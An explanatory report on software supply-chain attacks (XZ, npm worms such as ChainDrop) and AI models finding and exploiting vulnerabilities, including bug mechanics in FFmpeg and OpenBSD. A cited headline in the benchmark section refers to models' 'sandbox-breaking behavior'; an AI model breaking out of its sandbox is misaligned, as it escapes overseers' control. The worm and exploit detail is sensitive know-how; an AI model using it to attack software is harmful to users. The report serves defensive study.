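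Nobody has shown that the attacker ever used the backdoor. A machine's location made almost no difference to whether it was exposed. Enthusiasts running the newest software were at risk, while cautious administrators were safe because they used stable distributions, which adopt new versions months or years late.

Freund noticed the XZ backdoor by chance, because it was slow and he happened to be timing something else on the affected machine. Open source helped after that, since he could read the code and identify the cause himself. SolarWinds customers had no source code to read, and that backdoor went unnoticed for months. If the XZ backdoor had been slightly faster, it would quite likely have been in Ubuntu 24.04, on servers that keep the same version for years.

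### How a package spreads itself

XZ had one target and one carefully built release. A self-spreading package, or worm, needs no such preparation for each victim.

When a developer installs an infected package, its code runs on the developer's laptop, or on the build server that assembles the company's software, and searches for passwords and tokens. If it finds a credential for npm, it queries the registry for the packages that credential can publish. It downloads each of them, adds a copy of itself, raises the version number slightly and publishes the result. Other developers' tools then fetch those releases as routine updates. Some of those developers maintain packages too, so the process repeats with their credentials.

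The infected packages still work because the worm leaves their original code unchanged, so a company's own tests pass. The attacker doesn't need to do anything after the first theft, because the worm uses each victim's account to infect the next.

On 8 September 2025, an attacker used a fake website to trick one npm maintainer and altered 18 popular packages with billions of weekly downloads. The malicious code only tried to steal cryptocurrency and did not spread by itself. Researchers quoted by Krebs on Security (2025) thought the attack could have been much worse and credited a response that took only hours.

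Shai-Hulud, the first of these worms to spread widely on npm, appeared the following week. GitHub, which runs npm, learned of it on 14 September, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). Sonatype's *Ongoing npm Software Supply Chain Attack Exposes New Risks* (2025) counted more than 180 infected packages, and SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* later reported 195 packages and over 500 malicious releases. A second version in November 2025 ran before installation finished, so even a failed installation could infect a machine. It also read credentials from a build server's memory, where they might exist for only a few minutes.

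### Trivy, LiteLLM and Axios

In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, Aqua Security's scanner, which many developers run automatically to look for known vulnerabilities. A scanner on a build server can often reach the credentials for everything the server publishes. TeamPCP used the credentials it stole to launch CanisterWorm on npm. The Daily Perspective's *Blockchain-Backed Worm Spreads Across npm as Supply Chain Attacks Escalate* (2026) reported 47 infected packages on 22 March, and five days later its *Self-spreading worm weaponises npm, targets Iran with destructive wiper* (2026) reported more than 140.

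LiteLLM, a Python library that connects programs to many different AI models, used Trivy in its build process. On 24 March, malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI. A week later, attackers used a stolen long-lived npm token to publish malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests.

The known victims include organizations in Europe and the United States. The European Union's security team, CERT-EU, traced a data theft from the European Commission's cloud account to Trivy. In the United States, Mercor, which recruits experts to train AI models, said the LiteLLM compromise had affected it, and OpenAI replaced the certificate that identifies its Mac applications because its release process had run the malicious version of Axios. CanisterWorm carried a data-wiping program that its makers aimed at Iran. This list includes only victims who came forward or whom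 others identified, so it can't be used to rank countries by harm.

*Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon has linked a North Korean group to the surge in attacks on open-source packages. Other companies call this group Sapphire Sleet or BlueNoroff, and Microsoft had already blamed it for the Axios compromise. The group was not behind every attack that March, since a separate group, TeamPCP, compromised Trivy.

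Later attacks became harder to attribute. By mid-May, TeamPCP's next worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, had infected more than 170 npm packages and a few on PyPI, according to *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026). *Опубликованы подробности последствий крупнейшей в 2026 году атаки на открытый код* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the worm's complete source code became public on 12 May. Anyone can now adapt it, so a worm that contains Shai-Hulud's code may have no connection to the people who wrote that code.

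### ChainDrop, hour by hour

The ChainDrop worm began spreading on 4 August 2026 with keyv, a JavaScript library for storing and looking up data. The fullest account is *ChainDrop npm Worm*, by Likhith (2026) of the security company StepSecurity. The attackers controlled the maintainer's GitHub account. At 09:02 UTC they added the worm to keyv's source code, along with a test asserting that the harmful script belonged there, and they deleted the test shortly before the release. The project's own release process published keyv 6.0.0 at 09:35. By 10:28, eleven of the maintainer's packages contained the worm.

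Other people's packages were already infected by then. The first of these, a small document viewer, came out at 09:38. The first public warning appeared at 10:18. Infected packages from Ornikar, a French driving school, followed at 10:19, and two from Deliveroo, the British food delivery company, at 10:33. npm started removing releases at 10:39. The infection had spread from one maintainer's account to companies in at least two countries in less than an hour, much faster than any national authority could have reacted.

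Unit 42 (2026), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw related traffic from victims in North America, Europe, Asia and Africa. It also found that the worm checks the computer's language and stops if it is Russian, though whoever runs the worm can remove this check. The worm used the Ethereum blockchain to look up the address of the server that received the stolen data, so the attackers could change servers with a single transaction, and they did so that same day.

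Published counts of the damage differ by a factor of three.

| Source | Packages | Malicious releases |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | more than 400 | not given |
| Likhith, up to 13:20 UTC | 444 | 2,212 |
| Aikido, a security company | 868 | 1,381 |
| Singapore's cyber agency | not given | over 1,300 |
| Trent, citing later tallies | more than 1,300 | more than 2,200 |

The 444 packages are the original eleven plus 433 that the worm infected. SecurityWeek's *Over 400 NPM Packages Infected in ChainDrop Supply Chain Attack* explains that there were many more releases than packages because the worm republished old versions with its code added.

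The figure of 1,300 packages may have started as a count of releases. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* quotes Aikido's count of 868 packages and 1,381 releases, and CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) uses the number for releases. TechRadar's headline could also be correct for a later count, because an Aikido researcher separately gave a running total of more than 1,280 packages. Aikido listed more packages than Likhith but fewer releases, so neither list was complete. If both are accurate, the worm infected at least 868 packages and published at least 2,212 malicious releases.

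### Two billion installs and ten known infections

Most readers will have seen the figure of two billion monthly installs, reported in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). It is consistent with the original eleven packages' combined total of about 515 million downloads a week. The figure measures how often machines fetched these packages in an ordinary month before the attack, not how many machines the worm infected.

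Three packages account for most of the total: keyv (154 million downloads a week), flat-cache (150 million) and file-entry-cache (148 million). The numbers are close because the same projects tend to use all three, so one installation often counts three times. Repeat downloads by build servers inflate the total further.

The malicious releases were also available only briefly. npm's default version of keyv went back to a safe one at about 11:15, after 100 minutes. At its usual rate, keyv would have been downloaded about 1.5 million times in that period. That figure is far too high as an estimate of infections, because the malicious release was the first of a new major version, version 6, and projects that accepted only compatible updates to version 5 would not have received it.

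Direct evidence of infections gives much smaller numbers than the download figures. StepSecurity checked about 44,000 public runs of automated build jobs from an eight-hour window and found 15 that had contacted the attackers' server. Five were its own experiments, and the other ten all belonged to Backstage, a widely used tool for software teams. Unit 42 detected the worm running in ten environments. Both companies mainly see organizations that use their products, and neither count would include a private laptop. The real number of infected machines must be higher, since over a dozen organizations lost publishing credentials, but no published evidence supports a number close to the download figures.

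Backstage ran the malicious code even though it had taken the usual precaution of keeping a lockfile, a list of the exact version of every dependency. The worm never changed the lockfile, but one of the project's tests created a new application from scratch and installed the latest version of everything without using it. Backstage suffered no known loss. The jobs held no long-lived secrets, and StepSecurity found no evidence that the worm had stolen any.

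Lockfiles made recovery harder for projects that had saved the bad version. Unit 42 found that machines that installed it during the attack kept it in their lockfiles and local caches even after npm restored a clean release. An administrator had to remove it from each machine.

### What makes a worm die out

Later worms with similar abilities have barely spread. *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) describes sckit, which appeared on 23 September 2026 in one package on npm and one on PyPI, both from the company MemTensor. It contained commands for publishing to both registries, so it could have moved between JavaScript and Python projects, but researchers found it in no other package. On 8 October another relative of Shai-Hulud appeared in a single package from Tensorlake, according to Trent, and researchers flagged it within minutes.

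Epidemiologists would ask how many new infections each infection causes. For these worms, the number that matters is R, the new publishing accounts taken per account taken. A simple model multiplies four things:

R = m × e × c × u.

Here m is the number of machines that install an account's malicious releases before someone removes them, and e is the share of those machines on which the harmful code runs. Among the machines where it runs, c is the share that hold a credential that can publish without a person's approval, and u is the share of those credentials that belong to accounts the worm doesn't already control. All the values below are invented to illustrate the model.

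| Illustrative case | m | e | c | u | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special defences | 500 | 80% | 1% | 75% | 3 |
| Half the machines wait until the bad releases are gone | 250 | 80% | 1% | 75% | 1.5 |
| In addition, half of the rest block installation scripts | 250 | 40% | 1% | 75% | 0.75 |
| No waiting or blocking, but three-quarters of credentials need a person's approval | 500 | 80% | 0.25% | 75% | 0.75 |

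With R at 3, one stolen account leads to 3 more, then 9, 27 and 81, for a total of 121 accounts after four rounds. With R at 0.75, each round is smaller than the last, and the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.75), or four accounts. Because the factors multiply, two mediocre defences can together bring R below 1. Growth also slows as u falls, because more of the credentials the worm finds are ones it already has.

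But the average hides very large differences between accounts. Zimmermann and colleagues found that 20 maintainers' accounts could reach over half of npm. Suppose R is 0.75 for a typical account with 250 installations, but the first account the attacker steals has 50,000. That account leads directly to 150 new ones, and later rounds add about 450 more. The worm still dies out, but only after taking about 600 accounts. ChainDrop started from an account of roughly this kind, while Tensorlake's package had about 12,000 downloads a week.

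ChainDrop's R cannot be calculated from the published lists. Infected packages are the wrong unit for estimating it, although a graph of them would fit Trent's description of such worms as spreading exponentially. Of the 433 packages that the worm infected, 293 were in three groups, named for ServiceTitan, OneReach and OneReach's development kit, and a single stolen credential might account for each group. The worm took credentials from over a dozen organizations. The keyv release could have infected all of them directly, or they could have infected each other in a chain, and R would be quite different in the two cases.

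### Locks on the publishing account

Two-factor login requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. It blocks a thief who has only the password, although a convincing fake website can collect the code too. Automation leaves a larger gap, because a build server can't type a code. npm therefore allowed tokens that skip the second factor. Microsoft found that ChainDrop checked whether the tokens it stole could do this.

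GitHub (2026) lists two changes that narrow the gap. Since June, npm has made a high-impact account read-only for 72 hours if someone changes its email address or uses a recovery code, which gives the owner time to notice. Since May, maintainers have been able to turn on staged publishing, in which a new release waits until a person approves it with a second factor. Staged publishing would interrupt the loop, because stealing a build server's credentials would no longer be enough to publish anything. But it is optional, and maintainers with the least time for security are probably the least likely to turn it on.

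GitHub has also recommended trusted publishing, which uses short-lived publishing permissions. The maintainer registers the project's release process with npm in advance. When the process runs, it proves its identity and receives a permission that soon expires, so there is no lasting token to steal. npm also attaches a signed record, called provenance, of which source code and process produced the release. This looked like a good defense after the Axios attack, because the attackers had published by hand with an old token and the missing record was the clearest sign that something was wrong.

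The ChainDrop attackers controlled the maintainer's GitHub account, so they changed the source code and let the genuine release process publish it. All eleven releases had valid provenance, which correctly recorded the code that went into each one but couldn't show whether the maintainer had agreed to it. The same thing had happened in May, when an attacker took over the build process of TanStack, a set of web development tools, and published 84 malicious releases of 42 packages in six minutes. GDS K S (2026), in *TanStack shipped a postmortem for the 42-package npm compromise*, notes that the attacker hadn't stolen any maintainer's npm credentials.

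GitHub still calls removing long-lived credentials "the number one thing you can do" against these attacks. This seems right for limiting the spread from victim to victim, since ChainDrop's later infections relied mostly on stolen tokens. But removing those credentials moves the risk from the npm account to the GitHub account, and a project remains easy to take over if one person can change its source code alone. Requiring a second person to approve each change would help, but many important packages have only one maintainer.

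### Waiting, and refusing to run

A waiting period can keep out malicious releases because they rarely stay available for long. Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot has ignored new versions for three days by default unless they fix a known vulnerability. Microsoft also advises developers to set a minimum age for anything npm installs. A one-day minimum would have kept the malicious keyv out of every project that used it, including the Backstage test that installed the latest versions.

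Waiting can still work if everyone does it, because security companies scan new releases as they appear and don't need a victim to raise the alarm. StepSecurity flagged ChainDrop's malicious releases within minutes of publication. But waiting does little against a patient attacker. The first malicious XZ release was public for 34 days. An attacker who expects a three-day wait can also write code that stays inactive for four days, though a worm that does this spreads more slowly.

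The exception for security fixes is necessary, but it works only when someone has labelled the update as a security fix. A fix included in an ordinary release is delayed like any other update, while attackers can read the changed code immediately.

npm's version 12 no longer runs packages' installation scripts unless the developer has approved them. ChainDrop depended on such scripts, so wide adoption would have stopped most of it. Attackers had already begun to adapt before August. Microsoft (2026) describes a July attack on packages of AsyncAPI, a set of tools for describing how programs exchange messages, in which the harmful code ran when a program loaded the package, and sckit in September did the same. These attacks still need someone to use the package. That probably gives defenders some extra time, but a build server that tests its software after installing it will often load the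 package within minutes.

### Checking that the release matches the source

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets the same finished file, down to the last bit. Independent people can then rebuild a release and compare their file with the published one. If the two differ, someone may have tampered with the build, as the attackers did at SolarWinds.

Whether this check catches a worm depends on where the attacker got in. Many of the releases that ChainDrop published with stolen tokens had no matching change in the public source code, so a comparison would have exposed them at once. The original eleven would have passed because the worm was already in the source, so rebuilding keyv 6.0.0 correctly would have reproduced it.

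XZ would have passed the usual version of the test too. Distributions built it from the release archive, and anyone who rebuilt it from the same archive with the same tools would have got the same backdoor. The discrepancy was between the archive and the public source. Comparing the two takes little effort and a computer can do most of it, but the generated files in ordinary archives cause many harmless differences that someone has to explain. A distribution can avoid the problem by building directly from the public source. Jia Tan would then have had to put the missing script in the public source too, where Collin or anyone else following the project could have read it.

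## 2016 to 2026: Automated and AI discovery of flaws

Most malicious releases are found quickly, but accidental flaws such as Heartbleed and Log4Shell can go unnoticed for years. Long before AI systems could read code, programmers could search for such flaws automatically by fuzzing, which means feeding a program random input until it fails.

### What fuzzing finds and what it misses

In 1990 Barton Miller and his students at the University of Wisconsin reported that random input could crash between a quarter and a third of the standard Unix tools they tested. Programs that test software this way are called fuzzers, and later ones use the results of earlier attempts to choose new input. A fuzzer testing a picture viewer starts with a valid picture, changes a few bits and opens the result in the viewer. If this makes the viewer run code that no earlier picture had reached, the fuzzer keeps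 the changed picture and alters it further. After millions of attempts, it has often reached code deep in the program.

A second tool, AddressSanitizer, stops a program as soon as it reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Without it, fuzzers would miss many of these errors because they cause no visible failure. A server with Heartbleed, for example, would send an attacker the extra data they asked for without crashing. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck ran a free fuzzer with AddressSanitizer on an old copy of OpenSSL and rediscovered Heartbleed within hours.

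Google started OSS-Fuzz in December 2016. It runs fuzzers on Google's computers, free, for open-source projects that many others depend on. By 2025 it had helped find about 13,000 vulnerabilities in some 1,000 projects.

But a fuzzer tests only the code it can reach, and a developer first has to write a small program that passes the random input to a particular function. Fuzzers also have trouble with flaws that only a very unlikely input triggers. A fuzzer that detects only crashes would miss a login page that accepts the wrong password. It would also have missed Log4Shell, since Log4j was doing roughly what its developers had designed it to do.

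Programmers call mistakes of this last kind logic bugs. The program breaks a rule it should follow, for example that unpacking a compressed file gives back exactly what went in. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested four ways of finding logic bugs with its Claude Mythos 5 model, using 21 known bugs. Nine were in the database SQLite and the rest were in three libraries for images and compression. In half of the trials, the researchers told the model which rule the program broke, and in the other half it had to work out the rule from the code.

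| Method | Bugs found, rule not given | Bugs found, rule given |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the code and tests its ideas | 11 | 20 |
| Model tries to prove informally that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Model helps a fuzzer | 0 | 1 |
| Model helps a symbolic execution engine, which solves for inputs that reach a chosen line | 0 | 2 |

The older tools did badly even with help from a strong model. Older models also did badly at reading code. Without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and the newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found 15. The sample is small, with 21 bugs from four projects, and all were already public, so a model could have seen some in training. But the same researchers also found new bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler and a part of Linux that checks whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel.

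### How an AI agent looks for a flaw

An agent is a language model that can run commands and react to the results. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers set one up. They put a project's source code and a running copy of the program in a container, a sealed-off environment with no internet access. They then gave the model a paragraph of instructions that amounted to asking it to find a vulnerability.

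The model reads the code and forms a guess, such as "this length is never checked". It writes an input that should make the program fail if the guess is right, then runs the program on it. If the program doesn't fail, the model may add logging, inspect the program's memory with a debugger, and revise or drop the guess. If the program fails, the model writes a report with the input and the steps to reproduce the failure. If it never finds a failure, it reports that it found nothing.

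The model first scored every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defined constants got a 1, and a file that handled raw data from the internet got a 5. The researchers then ran many copies of the agent, starting with the highest-scoring files. They gave each copy a different file because one agent would tend to find the same obvious bug each time. Finally, a fresh copy of the model read each report and judged whether the bug was real and worth reporting.

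Running the program makes bug reports much more reliable. A language model can write a convincing account of a flaw that doesn't exist, but AddressSanitizer reports a memory error only when one occurs as the program runs. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found and checked this way, and all were real. Logic bugs have no equally reliable check, so reports of them are likely to be false more often.

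### Two old bugs, and why nobody had found them

FFmpeg is a library for playing and converting video, and nearly every large service that handles video uses it. Researchers have written papers on how to fuzz libraries like it, but Claude Mythos Preview still found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg.

The flaw is in how FFmpeg decodes H.264, a very common video format. Each frame consists of one or more slices, and each slice consists of small blocks of pixels. To smooth the edges between blocks, FFmpeg needs to know whether neighbouring blocks belong to the same slice, so it keeps a table with a slice number for each block's position. Each entry can hold a number up to 65,535. FFmpeg initially sets every entry to 65,535 to mark that the position has not yet been assigned to a slice.

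The counter that numbers the slices has no such limit. If an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last one is number 65,535. When FFmpeg checks whether a block at the edge of that slice has a neighbour, it compares the slice's number with the 65,535 that means "nobody", finds a match, and treats a nonexistent block as real. It then writes outside the memory set aside for the picture.

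Real videos have a handful of slices per frame, so nobody ever saw this happen. A fuzzer almost certainly wouldn't produce 65,536 valid slices by chance, and it can't measure its progress towards that number because slice 40,000 runs the same code as slice 4. The flaw was also hard for human reviewers to spot. A programmer chose the marker in 2003, when it was harmless, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Each line looks reasonable, and reviewers would see the problem only if they connected the size of the table with the range of a counter somewhere else.

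However, Carlini and colleagues say the flaw lets an attacker write only a few bytes and would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and also found other flaws.

The oldest flaw the model found was 27 years old, in OpenBSD, the operating system whose developers made LibreSSL. When two computers exchange data, the receiver confirms which bytes have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. If the receiver has confirmed bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the list contains one gap, which starts at byte 11. The next confirmation may close that gap or reveal a new one beyond byte 20. It shouldn't be able to do both in the way that triggers the flaw, because it would have to start at or before byte 11 and also after byte 20.

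OpenBSD compared two positions by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the result was negative. The result had to fit in 32 bits, so anything above 2,147,483,647 wrapped around and became negative. OpenBSD also never checked that the starting point was plausible. With a starting point of 2,147,483,666, subtracting 11 gives 2,147,483,655, which is too large and wraps around, so OpenBSD treats the point as before 11. Subtracting 20 gives 2,147,483,646, which fits, so OpenBSD also treats the point as after 20. It then deletes the only hole, tries to attach a new one to the now-empty list, and crashes. Anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it repeatedly.

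The run that found this bug cost less than $50, but that figure understates the cost of finding it. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs on OpenBSD and couldn't know in advance which one would succeed. The same runs produced several dozen other findings, so even the total is low compared with a specialist's salary.

### From one SQLite bug to thousands of findings

In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent built by its Project Zero security team and Google DeepMind, had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite. SQLite's developers fixed it the day it was reported, before the faulty code was in an official release, so no users were at risk. Google's researchers later ran a fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time without finding the bug.

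In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in real open-source programs, so they could tell which ones the systems missed. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted (Ganglani, *AI Pentesting Agents*, 2026).

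In January 2026 OpenSSL's maintainers published 12 vulnerabilities at once, all found by an AI system from the start-up AISLE. Some of the faulty code dated from the 1990s, so it had gone unnoticed despite Heartbleed, the audit and new developers that followed, and years of fuzzing. About a week later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026).

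Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. When Anthropic asked it to turn bugs in Firefox into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on the same task. Anthropic also ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in projects that OSS-Fuzz already tests. Opus 4.6 caused a few hundred crashes, nearly all of them minor. Mythos Preview caused 595 minor crashes and gained full control of the program's execution on ten fully patched targets. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

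Writing for the research group Epoch AI, Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a clear jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws, but thought it unclear how much better it was at discovering them. That doubt is reasonable, since AISLE's system was finding old OpenSSL flaws months earlier.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven partner organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

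Benchmark scores rose just as quickly. In CyberGym, a model receives a project's code and a short description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. Language models solved under 20 per cent of its tasks at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the model starts with a rough idea of what to look for. In a larger test of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent in November and Claude Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3 per cent, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

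A published flaw may already be in a model's training data, so Carlini and colleagues turned mostly to unknown ones. The results include flaws in much of the software used in the card payment described in the first section. The public entries on Anthropic's list include flaws in OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and the Linux kernel. They also include flaws in NSS, one of the encryption libraries that Heartbleed didn't affect, and in wolfSSL, another alternative to OpenSSL, where one flaw let an attacker forge certificates for any website.

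### What "94 per cent confirmed" measures

A candidate finding is a possible vulnerability that an AI system has reported but no person has yet checked. On a dashboard dated 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidates from its models. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 per cent.

The high confirmation rate of 94 per cent means only that the firms could reproduce the bugs and thought they were real. A finding counts as confirmed even if someone else had already reported it, or if the maintainers would never fix it because attackers can't normally reach the code. The firms also worked mainly on findings rated critical or high, so the rate may not hold for the other 31,590.

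VulnCheck, which sells data on which vulnerabilities attackers use, disputes the figure. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic has withdrawn 419 findings and marked about 1,650 as duplicates. VulnCheck questions how the confirmed share could have risen from 90.8 to 94.2 per cent in the meantime, and takes the duplicates as a sign that other people had found and fixed the same bugs while Anthropic was holding on to them.

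The totals for duplicates and withdrawn entries are not counts of false alarms. In the dashboard's glossary, Anthropic (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. A withdrawn entry may be a mistake, but it may also repeat an issue that was already known, or have been replaced because someone edited its details.

Duplicates make up about 22 per cent of the 7,349 findings in Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck gives a rate of 4.4 per cent because it divides by all 37,966 candidates, but Anthropic can mark duplicates only among findings in the ledger. If duplicates are as common among the unreviewed candidates, the number of separate bugs is thousands lower than the headline total.

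### What curl's maintainers made of 45 reports

The best check on the quality of AI bug reports is maintainers' published verdicts. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which scans projects that sign up and sends them reports that no human has reviewed. curl, a tool and library for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, joined at the end of the month. On 5 November it received 45 vulnerability reports in one email. Anthropic's system had rated one medium severity and 44 low.

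Four days later, when 34 of the reports were public, VulnCheck counted 19 that curl's maintainers had rejected as vulnerabilities, six they had accepted as low-severity ones, and nine they had not yet decided on. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) covers all 45 reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, and his colleagues accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it described.

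Of the 45 reports, 41 (91 per cent) described a real problem, which is close to the rate on Anthropic's dashboard, but only 11 per cent described a vulnerability. Most of the dispute between Anthropic and VulnCheck is about which of these figures matters. For a maintainer it is the vulnerability rate, because a vulnerability needs an advisory and an urgent release, while an ordinary bug can wait. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". He also noted that curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, and that ordinary users had never run into most of these problems.

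curl may be a hard case, because many people have searched its code with good tools. The reverse engineering tool radare2 also joined OSS Scanner, and its maintainer, who writes as pancake, got 372 reports. In *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) he says that he could test every one of them and found no false positives. He was judging whether the bugs were real, though, and didn't publish a count of how many were dangerous.

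Severity ratings show a similar gap. According to Carlini and colleagues, outside experts hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at the findings in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had also rated. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of them critical or high. The maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent, though that is still about half. Maintainers know more than outside experts about how people use the code and whether an attacker could reach the bug, so their ratings are probably the better guide to risk.

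### Two exploited flaws out of 442

VulnCheck has traced the discovery of 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of those published in 2026. It knows of only two that attackers have used. One, in the publishing platform Ghost, let anyone read a site's database without logging in.

The low number exploited may mean that most of the 442 are of little use to attackers, as VulnCheck suspects. curl's verdicts fit that explanation. But the number would also be low if flaws were being repaired before anyone used them, which is the purpose of finding them first. In addition, VulnCheck can count only the attacks that somebody noticed, and many of these CVEs are just a few months old.

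The number is also too small for a meaningful comparison. Attackers use only a small share of all known vulnerabilities. If the normal share were 1 per cent, we'd expect about four exploited flaws among 442 ordinary ones, but the chance of seeing two or fewer would still be about 18 per cent. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare these CVEs with flaws of the same severity that people found in similar software, and check whether attacks began before or after users installed the fix. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

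### Whether the flaws can run out

In 2014, Dan Geer and the security writer Bruce Schneier both thought that if defenders and attackers can buy the same search for flaws, who gains more depends on how many flaws there are. Each repair noticeably reduces what is left for attackers if flaws are scarce, but changes almost nothing if they are practically endless. Geer was hopeful enough to propose that the American government buy every vulnerability on the market at ten times the competing price and publish them all.

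Repairing a flaw protects people only if an attacker would otherwise have found it, so the benefit depends most on how often different people find the same flaws. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, studied more than 200 secret vulnerabilities and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of such a stock in a year. At that rate, only a quarter would become known within five years (1 − 0.943⁵ is about 25 per cent), and most repairs would fix flaws that attackers weren't going to find soon. The same year, Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris found that different people had independently discovered 15 to 20 per cent of the vulnerabilities in their data within a year. At 20 per cent a year, two-thirds would be known after five years. The two studies looked at quite different flaws, since the owners of RAND's had kept them secret, while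 Herr's were mostly in browsers and phones, where many people are searching.

The overlap between two searches also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws are left. Biologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws in a program and another finds 80, with 20 found by both. The second team found a fifth of the first team's flaws. If it also found a fifth of all the flaws in the program, the total is 400. The teams have found 160 different flaws, so 240 remain. The method assumes that the searches are independent. AI models with similar training probably find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

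With AI the overlap seems to be much larger than RAND's figure. Pogorelec cites an unnamed security firm that found that five in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found were also found by at least one other leading model it tested. We don't know which programs the firm tested or how many models it used, but if the share is typical, attackers with rival companies' models could find most of what Mythos finds. That would make each repair more valuable and leaving a finding unreported more dangerous. Garrity found 18 cases in which someone had patched the bug before Anthropic reported it. These are better evidence of independent discovery than the 1,650 duplicates, although developers may have removed some of the bugs by accident while making other changes.

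The evidence on whether flaws are running out is mixed. Mythos found 372 more flaws in radare2 after pancake had already fixed everything that OpenAI's Daybreak programme found earlier in the year. Following them up with other AI tools gave him roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates. Firefox looks more encouraging. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Anthropic that each round of scanning had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". But he also said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures.

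These observations are consistent if each model can find flaws only up to a certain level of difficulty. Maintainers can fix the flaws one model finds, and the next model then finds harder ones. The number of flaws would be finite for any given model but would seem endless as long as models keep improving. New code also adds flaws. A project that scans each change before release, as happened by luck with Big Sleep and SQLite, can at least stop adding flaws that current models can find.

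### Who gets the strongest models first

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to win in the long run, but warn that attackers could have the advantage for a while "if frontier labs aren't careful about how they release these models". They base their long-run forecast on the history of fuzzing. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but fuzzing is now a standard part of defence. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a fuzzer only produces a crash, which someone with rare skills still has to turn into an attack, while Mythos Preview often found the flaw and produced the attack itself.

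Anthropic offers the same model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, but its safeguards block tasks such as writing exploits. Organizations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes another approach, in which customers get only the results, such as a patch or an alert, and never instruct the model directly. Which countries have access is a separate dispute.

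These limits help for a while, but the ability to find flaws spreads quickly to other models. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model, was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at spotting vulnerabilities, though well behind at exploiting them. Prices are also falling. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Seven months later, the stronger Mythos 5.2 cost $8 and $40, a drop of 68 per cent. If a search needs as many tokens as before, the thousand runs on OpenBSD would now cost about $6,400, which is well within a criminal group's budget.

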